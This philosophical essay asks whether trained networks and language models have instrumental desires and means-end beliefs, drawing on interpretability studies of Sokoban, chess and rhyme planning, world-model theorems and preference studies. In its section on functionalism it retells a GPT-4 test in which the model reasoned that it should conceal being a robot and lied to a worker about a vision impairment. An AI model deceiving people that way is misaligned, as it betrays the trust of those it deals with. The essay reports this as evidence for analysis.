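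On Dennett's version, a system has beliefs only if we can predict what it does by treating it as a more or less rational agent that believes what it ought to, given its purposes, information and abilities. Predictable behaviour alone is not enough, as Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs*. We can predict a pendulum without crediting it with beliefs.

An interpreter who credits Jane with the base of her desire to exercise will normally credit her with that desire too. These ascriptions don't name inner states, so there is no further question whether two states make up a third or cause it. The dispute between the reductive view and the separate-state view therefore loses much of its content.

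We can still ask whether a stray instrumental desire could ever best explain a person's behaviour. The man in the CoffeeWorld case says that the coffee is awful and that he wants to go there. An interpreter might credit him with inconsistent beliefs about the coffee, or with a desire he has kept after losing his reason for it. If the two interpretations explain everything he does equally well, an interpretationist can say that there is no fact about which is right.

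Even an interpretationist who considers more than the original situation should not credit the bare policy with the means-end belief that a reductive theorist needs. Suppose we credit the policy with wanting food and believing that the key leads to food. This predicts everything it does until the food becomes worthless. We would then expect it to take the coin once it had eaten the worthless food, and we would be wrong on every trial. The simple hypothesis that it takes the key whenever it has none predicts its behavior better.

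The longer list that guides an agent to the key from anywhere in a maze is a better candidate. An interpreter could credit that agent with wanting the key for its own sake and wanting to go round a wall as a means of reaching the key. But if someone opened a gap in the wall, the agent would still go round it. The more such changes an agent can cope with, the better the case for crediting it with beliefs about what leads to what.

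Simon Goldstein writes in a comment on pauldfr's Substack that he and Harvey Lederman defend "objective interpretationism", on which these states really are mental states, not just "as if" beliefs and desires, as some people will say. Their paper is about what ChatGPT wants. Suppose the best explanation of its behaviour is that it wants to answer a user's question and thinks it needs to know which country she lives in. On a view like theirs, it really wants to find out where she lives, as a means to answering her question, whatever is happening inside the network.

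### What a functionalist would look for

A functionalist has to know more about what is happening inside the system. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a common method for language models. Researchers list the typical functions of belief, desire and intention, find a candidate state inside the model, and check which list it fits. The paper argues that tools for inspecting a network's insides cannot settle which list fits without evidence about the network's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise consider both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act.

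For a functionalist, the original dispute is still substantive, because a network's base (its intrinsic desire plus its means-end belief) might guide its actions directly or through a further state that functions as wanting the key. If no state functions as the means-end belief, the agent has no base, however sensible its behaviour looks.

In a trained network, a means-end belief might be a pattern spread over thousands of units rather than a stored sentence, provided that the pattern has the right causes and effects. But language models sometimes produce something close to a written premise. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts a test in which GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason privately, the model wrote that it should hide that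 it was a robot and make up an excuse, and then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. A functionalist can treat the written reasoning as part of the state that linked the means to the end if it led to the reply, but has to look elsewhere for that state if the model would have given the same reply without it.

### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that something can behave intelligently without being intelligent. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within a fixed time. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the present one and produces its next line. It converses as well as a person only by looking things up. Block thought all the intelligence in the conversation belonged to the programmers.

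We can build a similar table for the key and the food. Our bare policy had an entry for each situation, but the new table has one for every possible history of what the agent has seen and been told. The entry is "take the coin" both after "the food is now worthless" and after "someone has changed the lock". The agent now behaves exactly like the planner. An interpretationist seems committed to saying that the agent believes the key leads to food, although it only looks up an action in a list.

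One reply is that no such machine could exist. If a person could sensibly say any of 1,000 things at each of 40 points in a conversation, the machine would have to store 1,000⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰ conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. So when a real system copes with that much variety, we can be confident that it isn't just looking up answers, and its good behaviour is strong evidence of a suitable inner organisation. But Block asked whether good behaviour would be enough without such an organisation, and knowing the size of the table doesn't settle that.

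An interpretationist can also accept that the machine has beliefs, because it responds to news about the lock as a believer would, and treating it as a believer is useful to anyone dealing with it. This position is consistent, but many people find it incredible, because no part of the table affects more than one history. We could delete the entry for "someone has changed the lock" without changing anything else the machine does, whereas a person who lost the belief that the key opens the door would act differently in many situations.

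A more cautious interpretationist could also require that the behaviour not come from mere retrieval. Inner organisation would then determine whether the system had any beliefs and desires, while its behaviour would still determine which ones. This requirement excludes the lookup table, but it again raises the functionalist's question of which kinds of organisation qualify.

Others consider how the table came about. The programmers worked out that the key leads to food, and the machine's actions depend on their reasoning. A trained policy also has a history, though it need not include anyone's reasoning. Butlin, building on the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency, links agency to such a history.

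But a history of training doesn't supply the means-end belief that the reductive view requires. During training, the fact that the key leads to food affects the policy through the rewards that follow. After training, the policy can keep producing the action even if nothing in it represents that fact.

### Recovering a model from a policy

Our bare policy serves a single end, but a policy that serves many ends seems to contain more information about the effects of actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can query its policy can work out approximately what each action leads to.

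The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can observe the state fully, and that the probabilities of moving between states don't change. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The agent's policy always gives the same action for the same goal and history so far.

A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as getting the key and then opening the door, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth *n* greater than 1, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could have. Here δ is the agent's maximum failure rate, which is 0 for a perfect agent.

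Let *P* be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another particular state, and let *P̂* be the estimate that we recover from the policy. Then:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If the true probability is 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Depth of goals | Maximum failure rate | Largest error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
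| 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 5,001 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Even an agent that is only a hundredth as successful as the best possible one reveals a fairly accurate model if it remains that successful on deep enough goals.

In the proof, we give the agent choices that depend on the probability we want to know. Suppose a worn key opens a door 70% of the time, and the agent must try it ten times, returning to the start after each try. The agent first steps left or right. If it steps left, it succeeds only if the door opens at most *r* times, and if it steps right, only if the door opens more than *r* times. When *r* is 6, stepping left has a 35% chance of success, so a perfect agent steps right. When *r* is 7, stepping left has a 62% chance, so it steps left. From this switch, we can infer that the key opens the door between about 64% and 74% of the time, without trying the key or looking inside the agent.

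Richens and colleagues also proved that a model can't be recovered this way from agents that pursue only immediate results. Even if an agent is optimal for every goal it must achieve in the next step, its policy may place no constraint on the probabilities. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. They could still recover a model with a low average error, as long as the agents did well on average at deep goals.

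Real agents are likely to be uneven in this way. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that a suboptimal policy that depends only on the current state and goal can't keep its failure rate under any fixed bound below 1 as goals get deeper without limit. They therefore test an agent on goals that depend on a single transition, such as the step from trying the key to an open door. With ten tries, a failure rate of 0.1 and a true probability of 0.7, their error is at most about 0.08, while the earlier formula gives a maximum of 0.23 for goals of depth ten. An agent may pass this test for the key and still have a completely wrong model of things that don't affect its success.

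### Whether a recoverable model is a belief

If we can work out from an agent's policy that the key opens the door, it may not follow that the agent believes this. Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves that a model is encoded in the policy, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier theorem on causal models, which does not establish whether the agent represents the model at all.

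The worn key example shows how little the agent may need. The theorem covers every policy that meets its conditions, including one that is just a table. Suppose the table has "step right" for values of *r* from 0 to 6, "step left" for 7 to 9, and some further entries that make the agent keep trying the key. We can recover the same estimate from the ten entries for *r*. It would be strange to call them a belief about a key, since the agent can't use them to decide whether to bring a crowbar. Richens and colleagues state the theorem for all goals up to a given depth, but their proof also uses only a small set of those goals.

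Such goals also demand less planning than one might expect. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and can't fully observe their surroundings, provided that they fail less than half the time. In the proof, after choosing its first step, the agent can succeed as often as any other agent by moving at random until it has made enough tries. It only has to calculate correctly which result is more likely. It may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has.

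A recovered model also differs from a belief in that beliefs can be false. If Jane is wrong about exercise, her mistaken belief still explains why she goes to the gym. The theorem's method recovers the true probabilities, to within the stated error, because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. Richens and colleagues show that the same method would recover the agent's own model, true or false, if we assumed instead that the agent acted nearly optimally according to that model. But that assumption presupposes that the agent has a model.

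Given the assumptions, the policy alone determines the estimate, so the policy does contain the information. The recovered model differs in this respect from the location of Cummins's house, which nobody could work out from the directions alone. But it remains doubtful whether the information is available to the agent, because an outsider extracts it by asking a series of questions and doing a calculation that the agent may be unable to do.

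An interpretationist can be more generous. An agent that fetches the key for food, water and shelter, but leaves it alone when what it wants is elsewhere, behaves as if it believes that the key opens the door. If it does this across enough goals, that belief may be part of the best explanation of its behaviour. The agent would then have a base for wanting the key, and with it an instrumental desire. But the interpretationist shouldn't rely merely on being able to fit beliefs and desires to what an agent does. Richens and colleagues note that this may be possible even for a policy that acts purely at random.

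A functionalist will ask whether the agent uses the same state to serve all those ends. The size of the task is some evidence that it does. Cifuentes points out that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a table covering them all would soon be impossibly large. A network of realistic size would have to reuse what it had learned about the key. But this argument is about what is practical, and it doesn't apply when an agent needs to handle only a few goals.

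A more direct test is to give the agent one new piece of information. Suppose it fetches a key for a hundred different ends, and while looking for food it finds that someone has changed the lock. If a single state guides all hundred, the discovery should change that state and stop the agent from fetching the key for any of them. If the agent has a hundred unconnected entries, it will stop fetching the key for food but keep fetching it for the other ninety-nine ends. The test is less useful for a network that no longer learns and has no memory of recent events, because it can't use the new information. Researchers would then have to change the candidate state themselves and see how many of the network's actions change as a result.

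## What experiments on trained networks show

Several research teams have looked inside trained networks for plans, altered what they found and watched how the networks' behaviour changed. These networks have no built-in planning module, so they learned any ability they have to work out means. For each network, we can ask whether it represents the end, the means and the link between them separately, and whether the means changes when researchers change the end.

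### Planned moves in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small grid onto marked squares called targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game without a model of it. Some of the network's activations (the numbers its units produce) carry over from one move to the next, which gives it a memory.

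The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes predicted much better from the network's activations than from the board alone. Their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes improved if the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

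A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the activations. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. They changed the activations to mark the short route as one the agent would never use and the start of the long route as part of its plan. The agent chose the long route in 90% to 99% of cases when the routes were for the agent itself, and in 56% to 81% when they were for a box, depending on which of the network's three layers was altered. Random changes of similar size led it to choose the long route in 4% to 34% of cases.

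The network therefore represents its means, and these representations guide what it does. This makes it very different from the bare policy, although training without a model could produce either.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studied another network of the same type and found its plan without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, each with a number for every square of the board. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. Other channels do the same for the other directions. The researchers classified 59 channels as path channels, which hold the planned routes of the boxes and the agent. A few of the others mainly represent where the targets are.

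The link between means and end is mostly in the network's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how some activations affect others. Certain weights extend a planned route by one square in the direction of the move, so they encode where a push will take a box. Routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a route runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it, so another route can replace it.

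The network represents the targets, the effects of pushing and the planned pushes separately. The targets function as ends because the weights make the network build routes starting from them. Representing a target's location doesn't by itself amount to wanting a box there, since a network could equally represent a square it had to avoid.

It is also unclear whether the network has beliefs about what pushing does. Cummins held that evidence must be able to correct a belief. If someone changed the game so that pushing a box right sent it left, the network's weights would stay the same however long it played, unless it was retrained. The network is more flexible about routes. Bush and colleagues give examples of it planning in levels where walls appear and disappear. It may therefore use a fixed rule about pushing to form something like a belief that a given route leads to a given target.

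### Whether the plan is a further state

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network needs to store its plan between steps. They erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels from its current observation. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels.

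The network relies heavily on a plan it has already worked out, even though it always receives the whole board as input and could in principle work out every move afresh. This is the kind of storage that separate-state theorists describe.

A reductive theorist could reply that the planned route is part of the base. A high number in the "right" channel might represent that pushing the box right leads to the target, which would make it a means-end belief. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to stored values for actions, like those in the value table.

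This reply is plausible while the network still represents several routes. In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. At first, both routes were active in the path channels, just as someone might believe that two buses go to the station. But the channels for different directions suppress each other, so the slightly stronger route soon eliminated the other. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

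If the path channels contained only beliefs about which routes work, the second route should not have disappeared, because it would still have worked. The state that remains after the competition is more like an intention, such as Jane's intention to exercise on Tuesday instead of Thursday. Chan could therefore accept that the network has a further state about the means but deny that it is a desire.

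The numbers in the path channels also don't follow the simple calculation for the strength of an instrumental desire. Each move slightly reduces the network's reward, so a longer route should have a lower value, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the numbers don't reflect this penalty. The network usually takes the shorter route only because shorter routes tend to connect a box to a target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. If these numbers are the strengths of desires, they can differ from what the end and the link would justify, as a separate-state theorist would expect. But there may be no reason to expect them to match if they belong to intentions.

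A better test would be to move a target while a box is on its way there. The network would receive the new position at once, but the old route would still be in its memory, suppressing other routes. If the network kept pushing the box towards the old position for a few moves, its plan would have briefly persisted after the reason for it was gone. If the old route always disappeared before the next move, the plan would be like Cox's light, which is distinct from its switch but never stays on without it. Bush and colleagues show the network changing which target it plans to push a box to, but the targets in those examples stay where they are, so the network is finding a better way to achieve the same end.

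### Looking ahead in chess

An earlier study, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), found signs of planning in part of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The full program searches through possible continuations, but the researchers used only its policy network, which has no memory from one move to the next. This network processes a position once and assigns a probability to each legal move.

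They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve and a weaker version could not. In one, White gives up a knight, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook. Giving up the knight makes sense only as a means to the checkmate.

The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. The researchers replaced the activations for one square with those the network produced for a slightly different position, a technique called activation patching. Patching the square where the player's second move would end (the rook's square in the example) made the correct first move much less likely. The average effect would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square had a smaller average effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. The researchers could also predict the player's second move from the activations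 with 92% accuracy.

They also found a connection that carries information from the later move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking it had an effect at least as large as reducing a probability from 50% to 18%.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these results to the player's third and fourth moves, although the evidence for the fourth was weaker. He also found that the network processes alternative lines of play. When he disrupted the squares involved in one line, the network often switched to the other.

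Suppose we treat the later move as the end and the first move as the means. The network represents them in different places, and disrupting the end weakens the means. A separate-state theorist can say that the network's preference for giving up the knight is a further state that depends on its representation of the checkmate. A reductive theorist can say that the activations for the first move are just steps by which the base produces an action, like the signals that go from Jane's brain to her arm when she waves. The network starts again with each position, like the planner that discards its calculations, so we can't decide between these views by checking whether an old preference persists.

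Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, later found that the same network can work out the right means and not take it. They determined which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each of its 15 layers, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final layer chose a different one. Looking ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. The network still represented the later moves of the winning line, and these representations still raised the probability of the correct first move.

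The last layers tended to favour safe moves over aggressive ones. When the researchers altered the activations to counteract this tendency, the network found the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles. A separate output of the network estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97% of the puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

One could say that the network wanted to give up the knight but wanted more to play safe, as Jane may want to exercise but want even more to stay on the sofa. However, Jane wants to stay on the sofa for reasons unrelated to her health, while the network presumably learned to play safe because doing so usually helps it win. By the network's own estimate, safe play was the worse means in these positions, so the strength of the desire to play safe did not match the usefulness of doing so. A separate-state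 theorist can explain this by saying that the learned preference for safe play has its own strength. A reductive theorist can reply that safe play is a habit that interferes with what the network wants.

### Writing towards a rhyme

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To end a line with a rhyme that makes sense, a model may need to prepare for it several words in advance. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a poem that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the Anthropic team's findings. Before the model began the second line, some of its activations already represented the word "rabbit", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed these activations, it wrote "His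 hunger was a powerful habit".

Ending with "rabbit" is an instance of rhyming with "grab it" rather than a means to it. If the model wants to rhyme, its attitude to "rabbit" is more like a realizer desire. The earlier words in the line are better candidates for means, since they prepare for the ending. They also changed when the researchers changed the ending, as we would expect if the model had chosen them to lead up to it.

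Maar and colleagues point out that this evidence came from a few examples and one model that outsiders can't inspect. They ran a larger test on 23 open models. For each pair of rhymes, they worked out how a model's activations typically differ between first lines ending in one rhyme and those ending in the other. They then added this difference to the activations at the end of a new first line. For example, after a line ending in "brick", one model normally ended the second line with "every trick". With the change, it tended to end it with "sun and rain".

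To test whether the earlier words had prepared for the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. The new word had the target rhyme more often than chance would predict, and about as often in lines where the researchers had changed the rhyme as in ordinary lines. The model therefore seems to have chosen earlier words that suited the target rhyme, even when that rhyme had been changed.

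In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found much less planning of this kind in the Qwen-3 family of models. They say that a model plans only if its representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word and to write something that leads up to it. When they steered the models towards a new rhyme by changing the rhyme represented at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to it in up to about 40% of cases. The words before the rhyme changed as well, but with the steering still on, the model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the new ones.

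This result shows why the new words must serve the new end, and not just change when the end changes. Jane's craving for cigarettes, by contrast, would not serve her health.

The two studies may disagree partly because they tested the words differently. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme during the test, which might have hidden a small contribution from the words themselves. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model had only the words to use.

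In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in the largest models of three families. But when they replaced these activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B often switched to the new rhyme, doing so 63% of the time when they altered the most effective layer. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever switched, because they continued to rely on the activations at the last word of the first line. Since the information at the line break has almost no effect on what these two models write, a functionalist shouldn't treat it as a desire for the rhyme, and the activations at the last word are a better candidate.

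### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen found clearer evidence of planning in a simpler task, in which a model has to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", but the model must choose "a" or "an" before it produces the noun. They broke the models' activations down into features, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing, and found that some features already represented "accountant" before the models chose the article.

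Removing these features made previously successful models less likely to choose "an". Making them five times stronger greatly helped models that had failed. These changes had almost no effect when the correct article was "a", perhaps because "a" is so common that models choose it by default. Maar and colleagues found a similar result in all 23 of their models. When they changed the planned answer from a noun like "eye" to one like "heart", the models used "an" less and "a" more.

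Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the planned noun makes "an" more likely directly or by activating other features that promote the article. Strengthening the noun's features had a much weaker effect when they held those other features fixed. Much of the noun's influence therefore passes through further states.

The experiment bears on Cox's argument that a separate desire for the means would be redundant. If the planned noun could produce "an" just as well alone, holding the other features fixed should have made little difference. But the features that promote "an" need not amount to wanting to say "an". A reductive theorist can again compare them to signals on the way to a muscle, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they would stay active once the model stopped planning to say "accountant".

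The networks differ in what they store and what they work out as they go along:

| Network | End | Link | Means | Effect of changing the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Target positions, seen at every step | Mostly fixed weights | Planned pushes, kept in memory | Moving a target during a push would test this |
| Chess | A later move | Connections between squares | The first move, worked out afresh | The first move becomes less likely |
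| Rhyming | A sound or word, stored before the line begins | Weights | Earlier words, chosen one at a time | The words change, but the studies disagree on whether they suit the new rhyme |
| "A" or "an" | A planned noun | Weights and further features | The article | The article changes to fit |

A rhyming model stores its end, the rhyme, and seems to work out the means as it writes. Maar and colleagues found two components in one model that attended to the last part of the first line throughout the second. In four examples, changing just these two components reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect of changing the rhyme. This is close to what a reductive theorist would predict, since the model has an end and a way of finding means to it, but no lasting state for each means. The Sokoban network, which keeps its planned pushes in memory, fits the separate-state view better, so each view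 may be true of only some networks.

The language models in these experiments are much less capable than the best current ones. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size, so we can infer little about today's strongest models from the weak planning in theirs. They also suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to plan. If the model would have chosen "a" where the text has "an", training continues from "an", so the model never has to continue from its mistake. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output may put more pressure on it to plan, because a bad early choice affects everything that follows.

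### Whether models value things for what they lead to

Looking inside a network is difficult, so some researchers study what language models say they prefer. *Utility Engineering* tested whether models value starting states in line with what those states lead to. It had each model repeatedly choose between two described states, and used the choices to estimate how much the model valued each one.

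In more capable models, the values of states more closely matched what those states led to. When the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, the match was poor even in these models, so the good match didn't come just from being free to choose rewards for the final states.

Like the value table, a language model could pass this test without working out means from ends. People who write about exams tend to approve of both studying and passing, and a model might learn both attitudes from them without connecting the two. A better test would tell the model that the exam has been cancelled. If the model valued studying only as a way to pass, it should immediately lose most of the value it placed on studying.

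The LessWrong forum post *do llms have desires* objects that a model can't show that its preferences motivate it just by choosing between two options. People show that they want something by making an effort to get it. The post suggests telling a model that doing well on a task will bring about some outcome, and then checking whether it performs better when the outcome is one it says it prefers.

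*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) confirms that models' stated preferences are consistent. In seven models, values estimated from some of their choices correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held out. But the paper reports a gap between these values and the models' behaviour. On an action-based theory of desire, this gap is a serious problem for the claim that models want some things as means, because a preference for studying that doesn't dispose a model to do anything isn't a desire, whether intrinsic or instrumental.

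*Utility Engineering* offers some evidence that models' values influence more than forced choices. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they valued most in over 60% of cases. But naming a painting is easy, and the models did not have to do anything to save it.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) found that models' stated preferences were less coherent than earlier work had suggested. It used 100 series of statements, each varying something by degrees, and had models compare every statement with 30 fixed ones. The incoherence matters because someone who wants a means should want it more as it becomes more likely to lead to the end. A model might value a 70% chance of a good outcome correctly in one scenario and still respond erratically as the chance falls to 60% and then 50%.

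The paper also suggests that reasoning does more than size to make a model's preferences coherent. If so, models may partly work out how much they value a means when asked, instead of retrieving a stored value.

### Written plans and task lists

Maar and colleagues call planning implicit when the plan is in a model's activations and explicit when it is in the model's output. Many current language-model agents plan explicitly by writing down their planned steps, and some update a task list as they work.

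Suppose a user asks an agent to make a website faster, and the agent adds "compress the photographs so that pages load faster" to its list. The end comes from the user's request, and the list item states the means and how it serves that end, so we can find all three without a probe.

An item can also stay on an agent's written list after the reason for it is gone. While the agent is working on something else, the user mentions that all the photographs will come off the website that evening. The agent acknowledges this, finishes its current task and then starts on the next item, compressing the photographs. This looks like a stray instrumental desire, but whether it is one depends on whether the item is a state of the agent or only a record it consults.

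If the item is a record, the agent is like Gregory's shopper reading from a piece of paper. It sees the item, assumes it wrote the item for good reason, and concludes that compressing the photographs will help the user. That belief is false, but together with the agent's desire to help, it forms a complete base for wanting to compress the photographs, so the case is no problem for the reductive view.

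However, the difference between reading and remembering is less clear for a language model than for a person. A shopper has to take out the list and look at it, but a model processes everything in its context, the text in front of it, whenever it produces a new word. An item there can influence what the model does without any decision to look it up. For many agents, the context is also the main thing that carries over from one step to the next. If nothing written there could be a state of the agent, such an agent would have hardly any lasting states apart from its fixed weights. A list in a separate file that the agent has to open is much more like the shopper's list.

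What the item does matters more than where it is stored. We could delete it and keep the rest of the context, including the request for a faster website. If the agent still compressed the photographs, the item would have been redundant, as Cox thinks a separate desire would be. We could also replace it with something pointless, such as "put the names of the photographs in alphabetical order". If the agent asks what this is for, it is treating the list as evidence about what it should do. If it reorders the names without asking, the list is controlling its behaviour more directly.

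Even then, the agent may not desire the means independently of its other desires. Developers train language models to follow instructions, and the agent may be treating the item as an instruction. Like de Wit's participants in Amsterdam, it may just be doing what it thinks it is supposed to do.

A reductive theorist might also say that the agent still has its old belief. The words "so that pages load faster" are still on the list, alongside the later message about the photographs, so the agent may have inconsistent beliefs. This was hard to check in the CoffeeWorld case, but here we can delete the reason and leave only "compress the photographs". The agent might still guess why someone would compress photographs for a website, so the test would work better with an item whose purpose is hard to guess.

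If a written item is a state of the agent, it seems more like an intention than a desire. It settles what the agent will do, leaves the agent to work out how to do it, and has no strength to weigh against other things. Chan could therefore say that the agent compressing unwanted photographs is carrying out an old intention.

A written plan may also not guide the agent. Maar and colleagues mention research in which models that had been led towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning to justify it. In such cases, the model is already heading for its answer before it writes the reasoning. An agent might similarly write a list that fits what it was going to do anyway. To test this, we could edit the list before the agent acts, for example by changing which photographs are listed for compression, and see whether the agent follows the new version.
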